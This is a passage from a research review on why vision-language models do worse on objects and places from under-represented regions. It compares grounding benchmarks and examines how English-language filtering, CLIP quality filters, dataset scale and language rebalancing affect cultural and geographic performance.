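| Philippines | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Myanmar | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Timor-Leste | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
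| Vietnam | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Cambodia | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

Pranav and colleagues conclude that performance is lower for under-represented countries such as Timor-Leste and Brunei. This fits the question-answering results better than the bounding-box results. Qwen2.5-VL 7B has its highest IoU on Brunei, and all six models have their lowest on Cambodia. Across the 11 countries, the rank correlation between Qwen2.5-VL 7B's question-answering score and its IoU is only about 0.1 (1 would mean that both scores rank the countries in the same order), so its ability to answer questions about a country is a poor predictor of how well it locates that country's objects.

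Differences in the pictures may explain part of the gap between countries, because a country whose pictures contain many small objects will get a low IoU even if the models recognize them all. The sample is also small. If the pictures divide evenly, each country has 90, and a difference of less than about 0.1 between two countries could be due to chance. Cambodia's score is too far below most of the others to be explained by chance.

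The models did better on clothing, transport and festivals than on religious practices, paintings and notable people. Pranav and colleagues attribute this gap largely to the size and visibility of the objects, which would make it more about vision than culture. The models could locate distinctive things such as batik patterns and the chada, a Thai headdress, but had trouble with kaya toast, which looks like any other toast. Fine-tuning on look-alike pairs is meant to fix such confusions.

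RICE-VL also reverses GlobalRG's ranking of model types. Averaged over the countries, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.49 and the larger one 0.47, while Grounding DINO scored 0.42. The order is the same in *LENS* (2025), a general test with no cultural focus, where two versions of Qwen2.5-VL scored 47% and 48% and Grounding DINO scored 37%. But the order depends on the test, since Grounding DINO still came first in *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

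### Recognising a picture without finding the object

*Seeing Culture* (Satar, Ma et al., 2025) splits the task into two steps. Its Seeing Culture Benchmark has 1,065 pictures of 138 cultural artefacts from seven South East Asian countries. A question describes an artefact by its meaning without naming it, for example as the part of a traditional Thai wedding that symbolises the blessings of elders. The model first chooses which of four pictures shows the artefact. If it chooses correctly, it then draws a box around the artefact.

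OpenAI's o3 chose the right picture 85% of the time, but its mean IoU on those pictures was only 0.32. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 83% of the time, with a mean IoU of 0.16. Qwen2.5-VL 7B chose correctly only 54% of the time but was better at locating objects, with a mean IoU of 0.47. Each model had to locate the object only after choosing the right picture, so the IoU figures come from different sets of pictures, and Qwen's may have been easier.

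Choosing was harder when all four pictures came from one country, where o3 scored 74%, than when the wrong pictures came from other countries, where it scored 91%. Satar and colleagues attribute this gap to clues in the questions about the country or culture. A model can thus often find the right picture by recognising the country, perhaps from surroundings such as flags and landmarks. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2026) found that such surroundings can also mislead models. To draw a box, however, a model must know which object the question is about.

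One of o3's mistakes shows the difference. The model chose the right picture, a scene with several characters, but boxed the warok instead of the target character. This error fits neither of GlobalRG's types, because the warok belongs to the same tradition. The model had apparently recognised the scene but failed to distinguish the characters in it.

Satar and colleagues then repeated the second step for the same-country questions with the artefact's name in place of the description.

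| Model | Right picture chosen | Mean IoU from description | Mean IoU from name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 44% | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| o3 | 74% | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 0.17 | 0.31 |

All three improved by 0.14 to 0.18, so they can partly connect these names to the objects. They do worse with the description because they have trouble identifying an artefact from its meaning. *ValueGround* (2026) found a related drop in accuracy for cultural values. Six multimodal language models answered questions about values in 13 countries with 72.8% accuracy when the options were text and 62.6% when they were pictures. Some of the drop remained even when a model correctly identified what each picture stood for.

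The low scores of o3 and Gemini even when given the name are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the models do not know the artefacts or just that they write poor coordinates. Gemini's documented box format puts the top edge before the left one and scales every picture to 1,000 units, so a test that treated the numbers as ordinary pixels would mark correct boxes as wrong. A looser score would help separate these explanations, such as the pointing game that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, which checks only whether the model's strongest response falls inside the true box. Asking the same models to box ordinary objects in the same pictures would also help.

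Satar and colleagues cite a similar comparison from *CVLUE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of objects common in China. Qwen-VL scored 78 on RefCOCOg, a standard English grounding test, and 37 on CVLUE. However, CVLUE's descriptions are in Chinese, and its grounding pictures contain at least two objects of the same category. Its categories also include cows and potatoes, as well as culture-specific objects such as the erhu, a Chinese fiddle. Two smaller models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for the task also dropped by about 31 points. Much of the difference is probably because CVLUE is a harder test.

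### Models of 2026

General grounding has improved a great deal since these studies. In *GroundingPI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.7-Max beat Qwen2.5-VL 7B on every general grounding score it reports. Most leading models can now be tested on grounding because they can output bounding boxes. According to *BOP-Refer* (2026), this ability is documented for Gemini, Qwen-VL and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also produce boxes when the prompt asks for pixel coordinates. But the newest models in GlobalRG, RICE-VL and the Seeing Culture Benchmark date from 2025, so their results don't show how much of the general improvement extends to culture-specific objects such as a bayong or an ogene.

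The closest recent evidence comes from video. Satar, Ma and colleagues' *Cultural Moment Benchmark* (2026) covers 306 concepts from seven South East Asian countries and tests three abilities separately. Given a description, a model picks the concept's name from four options, then picks the video moment that shows the concept from another four options, and finally gives the start and end times of the moment in a different video. Even the strongest closed models got all three right for fewer than 30% of the concepts.

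Choosing the right name helped three of the six models recognise the concept on video, but recognising it had little effect on locating it. The Seeing Culture Benchmark shows a similar split between choosing an answer and drawing a box around the object, although the video task asks models to locate the concept in time rather than in space. People also find the material hard, and expert raters scored below chance on concepts from a neighbouring country.

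## The case that filtered web data cause the gap

A model cannot learn what a bayong looks like if its training data contain almost no pictures of one. The most direct explanation of the regional gap is that training data have too few pictures of objects and customs from much of the world. The web has far more captioned pictures from rich countries than from poor ones, and dataset builders discard many of the pictures from elsewhere, mostly by keeping only those with English captions. If this explanation is right, developers could easily fix part of the problem by keeping data they have been discarding.

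### Where the pictures come from

Web images rarely come with a reliable record of where they were taken, so Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used the captions instead. They chose 20 things found in most countries, such as houses, kitchens, cars, roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses. For each one, they collected up to a million image-caption pairs with that word in the caption from each of three English-language datasets: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp-1B and Conceptual Captions 12M (CC12M).

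A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts any place name from a caption. The system then looks up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places and their countries, and includes them in a second prompt for Gemini to name the country. This helps with names like Cambridge, a city in both Britain and the United States. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, the system had 91% precision and 93% recall. It did about as well on Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Yemen and Tajikistan, so the skew is unlikely to come from a failure to recognise towns in those countries. A separate classifier removed pictures that did not show the object, because a caption about a house may belong to a picture of the people who live in it.

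The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that named a place. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. The three datasets shared 12 of their top 15 countries. The number of pictures from a country correlated strongly (0.82) with its GDP. In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation was only 0.26 with population and 0.34 with the number of internet users. Advertising may be part of the reason, since several of the captions Basu and colleagues print are for things like a rental flat in Toulouse or a rental car in Vadodara.

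These shares cover only the captions that name a place, which make up less than half of each dataset. In Re-LAION2B-en, 17% of hotel captions lack a place name, compared with 83% of kitchen captions. Pictures whose captions name no place could be distributed differently, but the difference would have to be very large to remove the skew. For Africa's share of Re-LAION2B-en to match its share of the world's population, almost a third of these pictures would have to be African.

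All three datasets had already been filtered for English, so the figures reflect both the skew of the web and the effects of curation. To see what such a filter removes, Basu and colleagues also analysed captions in four other languages from the multilingual part of Re-LAION, translating them into English first. The table gives each continent's percentage of the captions that name a place.

| Continent | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
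|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| South America | 1.6 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

South America's share is 16 times as large in the Spanish captions as in the English ones, so a filter that removes Spanish captions removes most of the web's material on the continent. The Hindi figures are less certain because only five of the 20 objects had enough captions. Africa's share is low in every column, which is unsurprising because none of these languages is widely spoken there. Its share might differ in Swahili, Arabic or French captions.

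The number of pictures is also an imperfect guide to what a model can learn from them. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION2B-en, but its pictures are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges.

### Training with and without the English filter

The counts show that the data are skewed, but they don't measure how much harm the English filter does. To measure it, Pouget and colleagues trained the same SigLIP model on three versions of WebLI, Google's large collection of web images and text. The first contained only images with English captions. The second, global version had captions in all languages and very little filtering, mainly to remove sensitive and personal material. The third was the global version with its non-English captions machine-translated into English.

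The researchers trained three models per version with different random seeds, each on 10 billion pairs, counting repeats. Equal training makes the comparison fair, but the global models trained on fewer pairs originally in English because other languages took up part of the 10 billion.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent, except for COCO, where the score is recall at 1.

| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated | Change from English only to translated |
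|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 | +1.4 |
| Google Landmarks v2 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 | +5.6 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 | +1.0 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 | +1.7 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 | −2.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 | −5.3 |
| COCO, finding the picture | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 | −5.1 |

All seven changes in the last column are statistically significant. The translated global data improved results on every geographically varied test and worsened them on both standard ones. The largest gain was on landmarks, where a model has to know the name of a particular building. The English-only model mistook two landmarks for similar-looking buildings in Canada, labelling the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto and the cathedral of São Paulo as the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal.

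Without translation, the global data barely changed the results on Dollar Street and GeoDE. The gains of 0.3 and 0.2 points are within the margins of error, although the paper describes both global versions as significantly better on all four tests. The gains were probably small because the test labels are in English. A model trained on captions in many languages sees more kinds of stove but gets less training in connecting them to the word "stove". Translating the captions keeps the extra pictures and pairs them with English text. For a product that people use only in English, removing the filter may therefore do little unless the developer also translates the captions.

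Even with translation, errors fall by only about a tenth on landmarks, an eighth on GeoDE, and less than 3% on Dollar Street. The Dollar Street average hides some of the effect, because accuracy rose for Africa and South America but fell for North America and Europe. Still, the English filter alone cannot explain most of the errors on household objects.

The evidence for image retrieval is weaker still. On Crossmodal-3600, with English or translated captions, the three versions did not differ significantly, and the English-only model scored slightly higher. Pouget and colleagues think this is because the collection comes from Open Images, which is mostly Western, and tourists probably took many of the other photographs. Of the 100 pictures for Arabic, 12 show cars. Their explanation may well be right, but the case still depends on classification results. None of these tests involves ranking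 pictures of breakfasts from many countries or drawing a box around a bayong.

### Recognising the country from the picture alone

Because the wording of labels affects classification, Pouget and colleagues also tested the image encoder alone, using geo-localisation, the task of predicting where someone took a picture. They kept the encoder fixed and took its vectors for a few pictures from each country, at most 5, 10 or 25. They then fitted a linear classifier to these vectors, which has an exact solution:

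$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ is the vector of one picture, and the matching row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column for that picture's country and 0 elsewhere. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights in $W$ small. The classifier multiplies a new picture's vector by $W$ and picks the country with the highest score. With so few examples, it can succeed only if the encoder already separates countries fairly clearly.

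With up to 25 pictures per country, the English-only encoder identified the correct country for 23.2% of the GeoDE pictures, compared with 37.1% for the global encoder and 36.5% for the translated one. In the same order, the figures were 24.4%, 30.1% and 29.2% on Dollar Street, and 26.0%, 34.8% and 33.9% on Crossmodal-3600. These differences are much larger than those in classification.

Training on captions in many languages rewards a model for recognising countries, because a picture from Turkey probably has a Turkish caption and recognising the country makes the two easier to match. Translating every caption into English removes this reward, yet the encoder did almost as well. The advantage must therefore come mainly from the additional pictures and what their captions describe.

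This is good evidence that an English filter removes visual information about places. It is weaker evidence about cultural knowledge, since road signs, plants or building styles can be enough to identify a country.

### Why the order of training matters

Developers may be reluctant to give up five points on COCO, so Pouget and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of data, either one after the other or mixed throughout. The total amount of training was the same for all models.

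| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Translated global only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| Translated global for five sixths, then English | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| English for five sixths, then translated global | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| Mixed, five parts English to one part global | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| Mixed, one part English to five parts global | 49.7 | 68.9 |

The data a model trains on last have a disproportionate effect. A model trained on global data first and on English data for the final sixth of training matches the English-only model on ImageNet and still gains two points on landmarks, a little over a third of the gain that global data can provide. The opposite order gives a similar gain on landmarks but loses nearly two points on ImageNet, so global data first and English data last is the better order.

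The paper also states that models pretrained on English data remain behind on culturally diverse tests even after fine-tuning on global data. For landmarks, its results support this only when the fine-tuning is short. When the last third of training used global data, landmark accuracy reached 49.2%, about the same as when all of training did. A model can evidently learn foreign landmarks late in training, but its ImageNet accuracy then falls to 68.4%.

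Mixing English and global data works at least as well as training on English data last. A model trained on five parts English data to one part global data gained 2.6 points on landmarks and lost almost nothing on ImageNet. But mixing requires training a new model from scratch. A developer who already has a global model can instead fine-tune it on English data for 50,000 steps, which is often enough and takes less than a twelfth of the computing.

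### Quality filters that prefer English

Quality filtering can remove most of a dataset's non-English material even without an explicit language rule. Web captions are often useless, so developers commonly keep only pairs whose image and caption match well. They usually score each pair with an existing CLIP model and discard it if the cosine similarity is below a threshold. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on English captions, so an accurate caption can score low just because it is in Tagalog.

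*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited this filter on CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of these passed. The filter keeps 30% of all pairs, which implies that only about 20% of the pairs in other languages passed and that English makes up roughly 57% of what remains. Among the other languages, Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western European languages had the highest pass rates. Rarer languages tended to have the lowest, so the filter widened existing differences in representation.

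Websites with non-Western country domains, such as those of Asian countries, also had lower pass rates. Hong and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, because Western sites might have better captions. In English text alone, the difference between Western and non-Western countries was smaller and sometimes absent, which suggests that much of the filter's geographical effect comes from language.

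If so, translating the captions before scoring them should let images from more parts of the world pass the filter. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, using 128 million pairs from CommonPool. They translated every caption into English with an open model that covers 200 languages, scored the pairs with a filtering model, and trained a small CLIP from scratch on the highest-scoring pairs. They did the same with the original captions and with English captions only. They trained each model for the same amount and report each method's results at the filtering threshold that gave the best average score.

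Scores in the table are percentages. The GeoDE column shows accuracy for the region where the model did worst, and the last column shows the average over 38 tasks.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3 | 66.6 | 32.7 |
| Original captions, all languages | 25.6 million | 31.6 | 68.8 | 35.0 |
| The same pictures, captions translated after filtering | 25.6 million | 30.4 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
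| Captions translated before filtering | 25.6 million | 32.9 | 70.9 | 35.9 |
| Both filtered sets, with original and translated captions | 51.2 million | 33.6 | 72.5 | 36.1 |

Translation alone made the model worse, as the third row shows. Web captions are often fragments, which translation software handles poorly. For example, the software misidentified the English caption "PURPLE AZALEAS UP CLOSE" as Cantonese and returned it with a spelling mistake. The benefit came from filtering after translation, which changed about a third of the selected pictures and raised the share of pairs with non-English origins from 42% to 57%.

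With ten times as much training, translated captions no longer beat original ones on average, and both scored 41.4%. The translated set still led on ImageNet and GeoDE, and combining the two sets still gave the best average, 43.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether pictures with English captions differ from those with captions in other languages. A simple classifier using only the picture correctly identified whether the original caption was in English 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The separation is far from clean, partly because the same pictures circulate in many languages, but it shows that the non-English web is more than a copy of the English one.

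The captions may also contribute to the gap, even when the images are identical. In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) translated Crossmodal-3600 captions from seven languages into English and compared what they mention in the same photographs. On average, sets of captions from three different languages mentioned 46% more distinct objects than sets from one language. A dataset with only English captions therefore omits some of what speakers of other languages notice in a picture.

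*WAON* (2025), which presents a Japanese dataset, reports that fine-tuning a model on English captions translated into Japanese made it worse at Japanese cultural tasks, while fine-tuning on image-caption pairs collected from Japanese sources improved it. Both sets of captions were in Japanese, so the origin of the material must matter as well as its language.

### How benchmarks reward the filter

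Developers usually choose a filter by training models on the filtered data and comparing their test scores, so the tests determine which filter they choose. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) turned this procedure into a competition. Entrants choose the data, the organisers fix the model and the amount of training, and each entry's score is its average across 38 tasks.

DataComp-1B, one of the three datasets in the caption counts above, came from the best of the organisers' own filters. They kept English captions of a reasonable length and sorted the pictures into 100,000 groups by their CLIP vectors. They then kept only the groups that were nearest to at least one ImageNet training picture, and from those, only the pairs whose CLIP score was in the top 30%. About 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs remained, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 72.3% without filtering to 79.2%.

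The procedure is partly circular because it selects pictures that resemble ImageNet's and then measures success on ImageNet, whose pictures come disproportionately from the United States. Averaging over 38 tasks does little to reduce this problem, because the average has a correlation of 0.99 with ImageNet accuracy. GeoDE and Dollar Street, two of the 38 tasks, together make up only about a twentieth of the average.

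Some later work kept similar rules. For one of its training sets, *HyperCLIP* (2024) kept only images with English captions that contained a word from ImageNet's list of about 21,000 classes. It then applied a filtering model fine-tuned on data including COCO and ImageNet. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, so a caption about one of the MaRVL concepts that WordNet lacks passes the first filter only if it also contains a listed word.

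In the SigLIP experiment, a developer who compared the three versions on ImageNet and COCO would choose the English-only version, while one who used the four geographically varied tests would choose the version trained on translated global data. When Pouget and colleagues compared more than 40 models, improvements on one group of tests generally came with lower scores on the other.

Yet in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, adding translated data raised ImageNet accuracy as well. The results probably differ because of how much English data was available. Nguyen and colleagues' English-only model trained on 16 million pairs, seeing each about eight times, so good pairs from other languages added new information. WebLI is far larger, so pairs from other languages probably displaced English pairs that were still useful for ImageNet. A smaller run by Pouget and colleagues fits this explanation.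 With one billion training pairs instead of ten billion, translated global data lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points, although that run also used a quality filter, which may account for some of the difference. If this explanation is right, developers who go by ImageNet scores have the strongest reason to filter by language when they have the most English data.

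## The case that larger unfiltered datasets will narrow it

Besides dropping their filters, developers could collect far more data to get more pictures of rare concepts. Suppose that one image-text pair in a hundred million on the web shows a bayong. A dataset of a billion pairs then contains about ten bayong pictures, and one of 100 billion contains about a thousand. A model trained on 100 billion examples is shown a bayong about a thousand times with either dataset, but the smaller one repeats the same ten pictures a hundred times each, and the model may learn little beyond those ten. Both datasets contain plenty of dog pictures. As datasets grow, scores on rare concepts should therefore keep rising after scores on common ones level off.

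Increasing dataset size alone does not solve some problems. A larger dataset from the same web has the same proportions of countries and languages, and a random batch is no more likely to contain both a bayong and a similar bag.

### Training on 100 billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the argument at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times as many as in the largest previously reported datasets. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by language or quality. They then drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from the full dataset.

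They trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each dataset, always for 100 billion examples. That meant 100 passes through the smallest dataset and one through the largest, so models of the same size differ only in how many distinct image-text pairs they saw.

"Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models" compares training on 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs using Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which checks whether gains outweigh losses across a group of results. The p-value was 0.9 for Western-oriented benchmarks such as ImageNet and COCO, which gives no sign of a difference, and 0.002 for culturally diverse benchmarks. With more data, the largest model's average error fell from 41.8% to 39.5% on the cultural group and stayed at 24.5% on the Western group.

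Half of the tests in the cultural group, however, measure how well the model recognises an object or landmark, and the other half measure geo-localisation, with ten example pictures for each place. The table shows the largest model's error rates in per cent.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, naming the place | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| GeoDE, naming the country | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
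| GeoDE, naming the region | 54.6 | 47.6 | 44.7 |
| Dollar Street, recognising the object | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| GeoDE, recognising the object | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Google Landmarks v2, naming the landmark | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| ImageNet | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |

When the training data grew from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs, errors in geo-localisation fell by three to five points. Errors in recognising household objects fell by only about one point on Dollar Street and hardly at all on GeoDE.

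The results for the smaller models further weaken the case for recognition. The middle-sized model got worse on Dollar Street, and the smallest got worse on GeoDE. Averaged over the three sizes, error on ImageNet, where performance had supposedly levelled off, fell by 0.7 points, while error in recognizing household objects from around the world fell by only 0.2 points on both Dollar Street and GeoDE.

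Separate signed-rank tests on the published error rates give a p-value of 0.004 for the nine geo-localisation comparisons and 0.56 for the six household-object comparisons. Six comparisons are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the significant result for the whole group clearly comes mostly from geo-localisation. Results on landmarks did improve at all three model sizes, by an average of 1.2 points.

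Wang and colleagues also estimated what unlimited training on each dataset would achieve. They fitted the curve

$$f(x)=\alpha x^{-c}+\varepsilon$$

where $f(x)$ is the error after $x$ training examples, $\alpha$ and $c$ set how quickly it falls, and $\varepsilon$ is the level it approaches. For the largest model, the estimated limit for naming the place on Dollar Street falls with dataset size, from 61.0% to 56.4% to 52.5%. For recognising the objects it is 43.9%, 44.2% and 44.1%. Such extrapolations are rough, but they give no reason to expect that longer training would reveal a hidden advantage of the larger dataset for household objects.

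### Gains that came before any repetition

Results from earlier in training are a sharper test of the argument. A model can see up to 10 billion examples from either of the two larger datasets without repeating a pair. The 10-billion set is a random sample of the 100-billion set, so the two should be equally good up to that point and differ only afterwards. The table gives the largest model's accuracy in per cent at naming the place in Dollar Street pictures and at finding the Telugu caption for a picture in Crossmodal-3600.

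| Examples seen | Dollar Street, 10 billion pairs | Dollar Street, 100 billion pairs | Telugu, 10 billion pairs | Telugu, 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 29.4 | 35.2 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 10 billion | 37.2 | 42.2 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 33 billion | 40.9 | 44.6 | 23.0 | 27.4 |
| 100 billion | 40.9 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 34.7 |

Telugu fits the argument well. It makes up only 0.036% of the data, or about 3.6 million pairs in the 10-billion set and 36 million in the 100-billion set. Models trained on the two sets performed equally well at first, and the gap opened once the model with the smaller set had to repeat its pairs. The model trained on a billion pairs never exceeded about 4% accuracy on Telugu.

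On Dollar Street, the model with the larger dataset was already 5.8 points ahead after 3 billion examples and finished 5.4 points ahead. For the smallest model, the lead was 3.4 points early on and 3.7 at the end. The lead grew substantially only for the middle-sized model, from 2.4 to 5.8 points. Having more distinct pairs cannot explain a lead that existed before any pair was repeated. That lead may come from chance differences between training runs, although it appears at all three model sizes, or from some difference between the datasets other than size. The strongest cultural gain in the study is therefore weaker evidence for the value of scale than one would infer from the p-value.

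There is also little evidence that the extra data helps models locate objects. Wang and colleagues built multimodal language models from the middle-sized image encoders. The score on RefCOCOg was 59.1 with the encoder trained on 1 billion pairs, 58.9 with 10 billion and 60.0 with 100 billion. On MaRVL, which uses statements about pictures from five language communities, the scores were 76.7, 76.2 and 76.6.

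### Five billion pairs, chosen in three ways

A developer who has 100 billion pairs may still prefer to train on the best 5 billion. Wang and colleagues compared three datasets of that size by training the middle-sized model on each. For the first, a CLIP model selected well-matched pairs with English text. For the second, they used a classifier they had trained on web data to recognise matching pairs. The third was a random sample of English pairs, so comparing it with the first separates the effect of CLIP's quality filter from the effect of language. The table shows error rates after 30 billion training examples.

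| Test | Random English pairs | Kept by CLIP | Kept by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 37.0 | 34.0 | 36.2 |
| Dollar Street, recognising the object | 49.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 |
| GeoDE, recognising the object | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Google Landmarks v2 | 44.2 | 46.4 | 70.2 |
| Dollar Street, naming the place | 72.5 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| GeoDE, naming the country | 68.9 | 78.2 | 86.8 |

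Filtering with CLIP raised the COCO result by three points but lowered the results on every geographically varied test, by one or two points in recognition and about ten in geo-localisation. Hong and colleagues' audit had linked much of the filter's geographical effect to language, but these results show that the filter can still lower scores on geographically varied tests when the data is all in English.

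The classifier hurt geo-localisation and landmark recognition even more, perhaps because it rejected captions containing little more than a place name. Yet it gave the best result for recognising objects on Dollar Street. Its 47.1% also beats the 49.0% of the same-sized model trained on all 100 billion unfiltered pairs, which had more than three times as much training. Filtering therefore does not always hurt recognition of household objects, and the effect depends on what the filter removes.

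Even the random English sample did nearly as well as the full 100-billion-example dataset on Dollar Street objects. It did slightly better on landmarks but worse on GeoDE. About 35% of the full dataset is in English, so it contains roughly 35 billion English examples, not many more than the 30 billion in the sample. The other 65 billion apparently did little to improve results on tests with English labels, much as untranslated global data barely helped in Pouget and colleagues' experiment.

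### Giving rare languages a larger share

Another option is to change the proportions of languages in the data instead of its total size. Wang and colleagues took seven languages that together make up 0.8% of the data (Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu) and repeated their image-text pairs until each language made up 1% of training. The remaining 93% kept its original mix.

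Rebalancing the 10-billion set reduced the middle-sized model's average retrieval error in these languages from 77.1% to 72.0%. Expanding the dataset to 100 billion pairs without rebalancing lowered it only to 75.0%, so rebalancing helped more than a tenfold increase in data. Doing both brought it down to 70.1%. The average error in the other languages rose by less than a percentage point.

The benefit varied widely by language. With the largest dataset, the error rate for finding the right caption fell from 79.5% to 65.8% for Swahili and from 71.4% to 60.2% for Filipino, but stayed at about 63.5% for Hindi. Only about a million of the 100 billion image-caption pairs are in Maori, so training repeated each one roughly a thousand times. The model still failed to find the right picture for 96% of Maori captions.

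Rebalancing helped less on the geographically varied tests. Their average improved by 0.7 points with 100 billion pairs and got slightly worse with the two smaller datasets. Most of that improvement came from identifying the country where GeoDE pictures were taken. Object recognition on Dollar Street and GeoDE got slightly worse. Rebalancing mostly improved the model's handling of the languages themselves, which matters to someone searching in Filipino but does not show that the model has learned more about Philippine objects.

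### Balancing by word in every language

Meta's researchers also keep captions in all languages, but they do not train directly on the raw distribution of web data. In their conference slides for *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that this would produce a bad model because common concepts dominate the raw data.

Their method starts with a list of words and phrases for each language, taken from Wikipedia text in 329 languages, Wikipedia page titles and versions of WordNet in 31 languages. A program identifies the language of each caption, looks for entries from that language's list and counts how often each entry occurs. If an entry occurs fewer than $t$ times, the program keeps all its pairs. If it occurs more often, each pair has a chance of

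$$\frac{t}{\text{number of matches}}$$

of being selected through that entry. In an earlier English version, $t$ was 170,000. With that threshold, a word with 17 million matches would pass on about 1% of its pairs, while a word like "bayong" with a few hundred would pass on all of them. A pair with several entries needs only one of them to select it.

In a language with few captions, hardly any word occurs 170,000 times, so the same threshold would leave common words unthinned. Chuang and colleagues instead set $t$ separately for each language so that rare entries account for the same share of matches, about 6%, in each. In a small test model, this raised ImageNet accuracy to 64.7%, from 61.1% with one threshold for all languages. The English-only model still scored higher, at 67.5%.

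That remaining loss is an example of the curse of multilinguality, the tendency of models to get worse in English as they learn other languages. Chuang and colleagues argue that it disappears with a large enough model and enough training. English captions made up 44% of their data, so they increased the number of training pairs 2.3 times, from 13 billion to 29 billion, to keep the amount of English the same. The table shows accuracy in per cent for their largest model.

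| Training data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Dollar Street | Google Landmarks v2 | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 93.4 |
| Other languages | 17 billion | 71.4 | 35.7 | 68.6 | 91.7 |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 37.2 | 65.8 | 94.3 |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 37.9 | 69.0 | 93.4 |

With the longer training, worldwide data beat English data on ImageNet. English data also helped the other languages. Adding English captions raised recall at 1 for image retrieval on Crossmodal-3600 from 46.9% to 51.5%. Even with the longer training, the next smaller model scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet with worldwide data than with English data, so the benefit also depends on model size.

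The comparison is incomplete because nobody trained the English model on 29 billion pairs. More passes through the English data might also have raised that model's ImageNet score. The experiment does show that a developer who more than doubles the amount of training can include non-English captions without losing accuracy in English.

Recognition also improved most for landmarks, where worldwide data added 13 points with equal training and 16 with more. The method may be especially suited to this test, since Wikipedia's page titles include many landmarks and the program keeps every caption that contains a rare title. Recognition of household objects hardly improved. With equal training, accuracy did not change on Dollar Street and rose 0.9 points on GeoDE, but the GeoDE gain disappeared with longer training.

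### SigLIP 2 and its successors

Tschannen and colleagues took a more cautious approach with SigLIP 2, drawing 90% of its training pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages, as Pouget and colleagues advised. The table compares SigLIP 2 with the original SigLIP, which was trained on English captions, and with mSigLIP, a version trained on many languages. The "So400m" image encoder has about 400 million parameters, and the "Large" one has about 300 million. All figures in the table are accuracy in per cent.

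| Size | Model | Dollar Street, object | Landmarks | GeoDE, object | Dollar Street, place | GeoDE, country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | SigLIP | 52.1 | 56.7 | 93.6 | 18.8 | 22.1 |
| Large | SigLIP 2 | 55.2 | 64.5 | 94.9 | 26.8 | 34.5 |
| So400m | SigLIP | 55.1 | 74.1 | 94.7 | 26.6 | 31.9 |
| So400m | SigLIP 2 | 55.4 | 65.6 | 94.8 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
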